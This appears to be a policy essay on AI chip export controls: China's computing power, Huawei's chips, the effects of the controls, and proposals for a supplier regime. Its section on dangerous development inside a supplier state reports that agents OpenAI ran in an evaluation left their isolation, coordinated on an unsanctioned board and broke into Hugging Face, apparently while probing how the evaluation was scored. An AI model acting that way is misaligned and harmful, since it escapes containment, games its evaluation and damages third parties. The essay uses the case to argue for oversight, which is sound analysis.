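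Comparing single sites can mislead, because a country may spread its chips over many smaller ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is about 14 per cent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had produced in total, twice the share one might infer from the Horinger comparison. But the estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which together with domestic chips make up most of the total. The comparison between sites also matters more for training a single very large model.

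### Huawei's chips and their foreign parts

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's estimated output in computing power is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

The Council on Foreign Relations made more generous assumptions about production and reached a similar result. It expected Huawei to produce 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

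The source of the parts is even stronger evidence about the controls than the totals are. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled such parts in large quantities. High-bandwidth memory is now the main bottleneck, as Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows.

| Ascend chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
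|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | High-bandwidth memory from foreign stockpiles or smugglers | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six would both have high-bandwidth memory and be supplied fully legally from inside China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

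Losing access to TSMC has also weakened Huawei's newest chips. The 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, while Cottier and Bye put the older 910C at 76 per cent of an H100's performance. Huawei probably used a smaller piece of silicon for the processor because SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, produces more defects on large pieces. The 950DT has faster memory than the 910C, and Huawei makes up for some of the weakness by linking hundreds of chips into one system.

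These are forecasts, and a breakthrough in Chinese memory or lithography would change them. But Huawei's conduct is consistent with a shortage. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

### DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips

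Chinese developers can still do a good deal with these chips. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips and said the chips were already handling large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the software as the company's production code.

*DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports that the inputs averaged 98,000 tokens, or pieces of text. Half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each then continued at 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek put revenue at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices.

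Software accounts for part of that speed. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that the system could reuse earlier results for 97.2 per cent of the input. The chips therefore had to process fewer than 3,000 new tokens per request on average.

This is a change since 2025, when SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its traffic on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. The December announcement concerns answering users, which is easier to move to new chips than training. But the move could help training indirectly. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute, told 科技日报 that every service moved to domestic chips can free high-end foreign ones for developing the next model.

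Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years because the software for domestic ones was unstable and badly documented, but acknowledged that they could train on domestic chips at extra cost when they had to.

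### Lost sales and broken supply links

The costs to suppliers are easier to measure than the benefits, because companies report their sales. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (2024), a discussion paper from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, applied a gravity model to monthly trade data from January 2018 to September 2023. After the controls of October 2022, American exports of processors and chipmaking equipment to China fell significantly. The data end before Nvidia began selling the H20, so they cannot show how much business companies later regained by selling weaker products.

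By Epoch AI's count, China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. Some of Nvidia's later losses came from China's own restrictions on H20 imports, imposed after the United States had agreed to allow the sales again. While AI chips were scarce, Nvidia could also use some of the H20's factory capacity to make chips for other customers.

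Research suggests that export controls hurt American suppliers beyond the loss of banned sales. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Crosignani and others, which found that the controls weakened ties between American suppliers and Chinese companies. The suppliers' share prices, profits and employment fell, as did bank lending to them. Suppliers that lose income this way have less to spend on keeping the lead that the controls are partly meant to protect.

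### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitution

Critics argue that the chip controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop what they used to import. The best statistical evidence for this comes from an older American rule. In 2007 BIS restricted exports of certain dual-use goods to China if they were for military use. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 after public comments and a review.

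Liu and colleagues followed Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods before 2007 and compared them with companies that had imported only the dropped products.

| Effect of the 2007 rule on Chinese companies | Change from the earlier average |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | Down 89.5 per cent |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | Down 55.4 per cent |
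| Research and development spending | Up 49.1 per cent |
| Patent applications | Up 41.3 per cent |
| Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the goods | Up 361 per cent |

The figures support both sides. China's imports of the restricted technologies from all countries fell by more than half, even though only the United States had imposed controls, so other exporters did not make up for the lost American supply. But Chinese companies then spent more on research, and Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications for these technologies. Imports may therefore have fallen partly because companies were buying from new Chinese suppliers.

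This is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but BIS did not choose the 18 products at random. It considered their military uses, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold them. China's government may have supported the technologies with more military use even without the controls. The increase was concentrated in companies that the state did not own, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress, because a company can file many without being able to make a competitive product.

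For AI chips, that last step has been the difficult one. Huawei has had strong reasons to innovate since 2020 and has done so, but it still depends on the machines SMIC can get. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly the 5-nanometre level, and Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years, until at least 2030. Equipment controls have so far come close to denying China the most advanced manufacturing, and chip controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive.

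The delay is much shorter for AI models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months and lists export controls as only one of the causes, along with a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's answers. Chinese developers have made up for weaker chips with efficient training, smuggled hardware and computing power rented abroad, so their models are not four years behind as their chips are.

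Kemp's centrifuge example suggests that delay will not keep a fixed capability away from others for good, because a 1960s design still works and more countries learn to build it every decade.

Some of China's substitution would also have happened without the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American controls on AI chips. It later restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chips, which kept Chinese customers for Huawei when Nvidia was ready to supply them.

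## Designs for a supplier regime for frontier AI

Most of the delay that chip controls have imposed on China comes from American rules, which allies have copied or had to accept. Several writers propose putting a standing group of governments in charge instead. Their designs differ widely because their aims range from slowing China's chip industry to stopping anyone in the world from training a dangerous model.

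### Four proposals

CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, published shortly after the American chip rules of October 2022, called for a coalition wider than Wassenaar, because Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have significant chip industries but are not Wassenaar members. Members of the new coalition would agree on what to control, tell each other about exports in advance, and coordinate customs and end-user checks.

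Advance notice would restore part of what CoCom had, because a government could object before the goods left. CSIS cites Project 909, a chipmaking programme China launched in the 1990s, as an example of what can happen without such coordination. Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive equipment before American regulators had finished discussing whether American companies could.

The Elcano Royal Institute proposes a smaller group of like-minded suppliers that would work alongside the four regimes and cover sensitive technology in general. It names the EU countries, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Canada. Members could set stricter criteria than the regimes do and address matters the regimes don't cover, such as foreign investment. Countries outside the group that endorsed a statement of principles would get more benefits than adherents to the existing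 regimes do, such as technology transfers or a place in supply chains.

Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards, and only countries that met them could import large numbers of the best AI chips. A country that fell short could qualify later. He estimates that these chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so most of the chip trade would continue as before.

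Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages. Governments would first set up a registry of chips, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add random audits and a paper trail that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, followed by security features in the chips. They would refuse chips to countries outside the agency only in the final stage.

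*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop any training run above a set amount of computing. A council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would decide which chips to control and how many each class of buyer could have. National authorities would issue the licences and share information about refusals, as Wassenaar members do. Inspectors would visit major buyers, and governments would limit how many advanced chips factories could make. The paper argues that voluntary measures will not be enough, because the incentives to break them are too strong.

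| Proposal | Members | Items | How members decide | Treatment of outsiders | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Allies, including chip producers outside Wassenaar | Advanced chips and the means to make them | Regular consultation | Controls aimed at China's advanced chip sector | Advance notice, customs and end-user checks |
| Elcano Royal Institute | Like-minded industrial suppliers | Military and dual-use technology | Coordination alongside the regimes | Benefits for states that endorse its principles | Information exchange |
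| Belfield | Chip suppliers at first, then other states that qualify | The best AI chips and the equipment to make them | An agency assesses each country's compliance | Chips in return for accepting oversight | Registry, audits, chip security features |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Potentially global | Advanced chips, including how many factories make | A council sets limits, with regular expert review | Quotas for each class of buyer | Inspections, chip identifiers, factory audits |

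Belfield's design gives outsiders the clearest reason to cooperate. AI chips suit this kind of bargain because they become outdated quickly. A country cannot stay at the frontier for long by stockpiling them, so it has to keep meeting the conditions to get new ones.

His case looks weaker on smuggling, which he described in 2024 as relatively small. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips provided about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. A government whose companies can get that many chips illegally has less reason to admit inspectors.

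Inspections could also take years to negotiate. The IAEA did not settle on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies could make the same objection. Belfield therefore proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen chips for tampering.

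Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production limits based partly on OPEC, the group of oil exporters that coordinates output. Critics already compare export control regimes to cartels, and this one would restrict output as a cartel does. Chipmakers could profit from the resulting higher prices at the expense of buyers in poorer countries.

### Pax Silica

The United States has already formed a coalition, Pax Silica, around the AI supply chain. It began in December 2025 with seven countries: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August the coalition had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

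On 15 November, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which a chip regime could hardly work without, did not sign, although the Netherlands has a link through the EU's signature.

The coalition does not commit its members to any export control. In the original *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories recognise the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. Each government therefore keeps its own policy. The declaration has no control list, no shared licensing criteria and no duty to report refused exports, so its signatories commit to less than Wassenaar members do.

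The San Francisco Declaration goes a little further by setting out a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies, including those whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). It also proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Members could eventually turn the framework into a control list, but the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

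Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the ten nations' declaration leaves open how members will carry out their commitments. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a related project that would compare cargo manifests with customs declarations and flag suspicious shipments, starting in Panama. This could help catch smuggled chips, but the largest known smuggling cases involve Southeast Asia.

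Pax Silica is also a poor starting point for regulating AI developers. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that in June nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

### A group of five chip suppliers

Belfield's agreement would need only five suppliers to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Biden administration had already started smaller efforts among them. Rasser (2023) described a fledgling "Chip 4" of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while American officials dealt with the Dutch separately.

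| Member | What it supplies | What it could lose under stricter controls on China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs for the leading AI chips, design software, chipmaking tools | Chip and equipment sales |
| Taiwan | Manufacturing of most advanced AI chips | Orders from Chinese chip designers |
| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines | Sales and servicing by ASML, which earns about 20 per cent of its revenue in China |
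| Japan | Lithography, deposition and etching tools, chipmaking chemicals | Sales and servicing by Tokyo Electron and others |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, some chipmaking equipment | Memory and equipment sales |

Suppose the United States proposes that all five stop servicing lithography and deposition machines in China's advanced chip factories, much as the MATCH Act would press allies to do. American toolmakers have already given up this work, so the Netherlands and Japan would bear most of the additional cost.

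If the group decides by consensus, the Dutch government can block the proposal or ask for something in return. But the United States could then use the foreign direct product rule to impose the control anyway. A Dutch veto would protect ASML only if the United States had also promised not to use that rule against members.

Under majority voting, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could pass the proposal and lose little themselves. The group would then depend on the Dutch government to enforce a measure it had voted against, and could not compel it to do so without a treaty. If the Netherlands left in protest, the other four would lose the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines. South Korea might also hesitate to set the precedent, because the next vote could be about memory chips.

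The effect of opting out depends on who else makes the product. If the Netherlands opts out, ASML keeps servicing its machines and the lithography part of the control achieves almost nothing. If Japan opts out, Tokyo Electron can keep working in Chinese factories that American toolmakers have had to leave. But South Korea does not make extreme ultraviolet machines, so it could opt out of a control on them without weakening the control.

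Controls that competitors do not share have already affected American companies. After the October 2022 rules, Applied Materials cut its quarterly sales forecast by about $400 million. ASML's chief executive at the time, quoted by CSIS, said Chinese customers could find alternatives to some American tools in Japan and Europe.

This group would do better to decide item by item, with a control taking effect once every member that makes the item or a close substitute agrees. Members that make neither could not block a control or force it on others. Each supplier would still have a veto, so the group would need a way to share costs, such as a fund for companies that lose servicing income. CSIS would rely more on persuading allies with an argument the Dutch government has heard for years, that long-term security matters more than short-term sales.

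Even these five do not control the whole supply chain. ASML depends on German suppliers, so Germany would have a strong claim to a seat. Taiwan's membership would be diplomatically awkward because most governments do not recognise it as a state. An informal group like the existing regimes could probably handle that more easily than a treaty organisation.

### Misuse by outsiders

A hostile government or criminal group can get access to a capable AI model by training one, stealing one or using one that somebody else built. Supplier controls have the most effect on training, because training requires many chips.

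Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers can also improve models with more efficient methods, and cites DeepSeek as an example. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips designed to stay within the 2022 American limits, so its success is evidence of badly drawn limits as well as clever engineering.

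Chatham House would add controls on access to models and checks on who uses them through the cloud. A government trying to build its own frontier model would find it much harder to evade all of these controls than just one. The controls would do less to stop a criminal who needs only a good open-weight model.

The supplier group could still reduce this risk by keeping the most dangerous capabilities scarce for a while, giving defenders time to fix software flaws or screen orders for dangerous DNA. The time they get depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. That gap may be only months.

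### Theft of model weights

Export licences do not prevent theft, but a supplier group could make good security a condition of buying chips. Belfield's agreement could work this way, because the agency's standards would cover security as well as safety. A data centre might have to meet one of RAND's higher security levels before installing a large cluster, and it might lose access to new chips if inspectors found that its security had lapsed.

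Chip controls also limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. Running a frontier model for millions of users takes a large number of chips, so a Chinese company that stole a model's weights might struggle to offer it as a commercial service. But an intelligence service would need far fewer chips to use the model for a few hundred targeted attacks, and it could probably get them.

The supplier regime's weakest point may be among its own members. The most valuable model weights belong to American companies and sit largely in American data centres, where no export licence applies. The other members would have to persuade the United States to accept the same security standards that it wanted buyers to meet.

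### Dangerous development inside a supplier state

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

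The usual export controls would not have prevented this. OpenAI is an American company, so it did not need an export licence to use advanced chips in the United States. Nobody had to smuggle hardware, steal weights or give a hostile foreigner access. A chip registry and location checks would have found nothing wrong, because the chips were with their lawful user and where they were supposed to be.

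The failure was in how OpenAI contained and monitored its own agents. Preventing another would take rules on how developers isolate models during tests, who monitors the models, and when testing must stop. It would also take a regulator with the power to enforce those rules, since that is not the job of export licensing officers.

The nuclear regime has a similar limit. It requires buyers without nuclear weapons to accept inspections but does not govern the weapons programmes of suppliers such as the United States, Russia and China. A supplier group can refuse to sell to outsiders much more easily than it can restrain its own members.

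Belfield tries to close this gap by combining the chip agreement with domestic regulation. Developers would have to notify their government before a frontier training run, and later submit a risk assessment or even get approval. They would also have to share safety test results before release. If the United States failed to meet the agency's standards, the other suppliers could in theory withhold chips and equipment from it. The threat would not be very credible, because these suppliers depend on American designs, software and tools, and some depend on American military protection.

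Al Ramiah and colleagues would restrict supplier states more directly, through production limits and caps built into the chips. Those measures could stop an American company from training a model above an agreed size. They might not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. A model below the limit can also do damage if its developer fails to contain it.

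The best argument for supplier controls on frontier AI is that they might make a government more willing to slow its own companies, if it knew that foreign rivals could not quickly overtake them. This is a reasonable argument for preserving a lead, but the lead helps only if the government uses the extra time to regulate. It could just as easily encourage the companies to keep going as fast as they can.

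### Objections from China and other outsiders

China rejects the idea that a few countries should decide who gets advanced AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the declaration's signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain. It argued that AI governance concerns all of humanity, and that excluding China would raise costs and deprive the signatories' companies of customers.

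China has an interest in this argument, and its own controls on critical minerals make it a poor advocate for open trade. But many countries that are not trying to buy weapons technology also resent rules they did not help write. Belfield expected large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to object if they lost access to chips because their AI regulation was inadequate.

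The Emirates have since joined the November signatories and gained better treatment under American export rules. They did this through agreements with Washington, and no international agency certified them. Rich states with something to offer may be able to negotiate entry, but poorer states have less to bargain with.

American pressure could make the resentment worse. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft American letter warning 35 signatories of Pax Silica texts that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. Such a demand makes it harder to present the coalition as a way to secure supply chains and easier for China to call it a bloc.

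SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular states, or used solely for strategic advantage, could undermine the legitimacy of the existing regimes and of export controls in general. Such controls also encourage other governments to use controls coercively and divert attention from stopping the spread of weapons. CSIS's coalition would be especially open to this criticism because its stated purpose is to hold back China's chip industry. A group that refused chips to any buyer with poor security would have a better answer if it applied the same standard to friendly states.

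Defenders of supplier groups can point out that India and Mexico were once sceptical of the existing regimes but later sought and gained membership in at least one. The Elcano Royal Institute adds that some governments criticise only the regimes they do not belong to. It considers universal membership unworkable because it would bring every geopolitical quarrel into the technical meetings. These replies weaken the charge that the groups are simply cartels, but outsiders still have no say in rules that affect them.

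Belfield replies that American chip controls already affect the whole world, and that his agreement would at least let countries earn access. This argument was more persuasive in 2024. Since January 2026, the United States has considered some sales of H200 chips to China case by case, so Beijing might rather bargain with Washington than submit to an agency's inspections.

### Ways to bring China in

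SIPRI hopes that reviewing China's stalled applications to the existing regimes might encourage Beijing to abandon national controls that go beyond the agreed lists, but acknowledges China may keep using them whatever others do. Belfield thinks including every country that develops frontier AI would make it safer, since none could then gain an advantage by ignoring the rules. But he thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage.

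The case for including China is much stronger for models than for chips. For now, the five suppliers can restrict the best chips without China's help, and giving China a vote would let it block controls that mainly target it. But the suppliers cannot keep a dangerous capability scarce if a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that has it.

Governments could therefore keep the chip group small and discuss models in a separate forum that includes China. They could start by agreeing on common tests for cyber and biological risks, and on which results should make a developer delay publishing its weights. China would have some reason to take part, because criminals can use an open-weight model against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones. It would have less reason if the other members treated the forum as another way to preserve their lead.
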